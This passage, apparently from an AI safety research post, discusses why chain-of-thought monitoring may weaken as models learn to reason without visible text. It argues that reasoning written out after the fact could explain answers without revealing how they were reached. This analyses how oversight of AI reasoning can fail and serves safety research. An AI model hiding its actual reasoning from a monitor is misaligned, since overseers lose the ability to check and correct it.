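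Anwar and colleagues also write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that recent frontier models have improved at working without a chain of thought, which already makes the future of chain-of-thought monitoring doubtful. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better performance without written reasoning. Newer models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone does not establish how much of the improvement is due to lower perplexity.

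Developers can lower perplexity or change the architecture without penalizing the text. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so developers have a strong reason to continue even if monitoring suffers. As models improve, they may solve problems that once needed written steps using only internal computation that the monitor doesn't read. An older model's need for written steps would then be weak evidence that a newer model needs them.

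The information reward might keep the text useful to a monitor in that situation, but it would not make the model depend on the text again. Anwar and colleagues note that text can be informative about an output even if it only explains an answer the model has already reached. Such an explanation could help a monitor predict what the model will do without showing how the model decided to do it.
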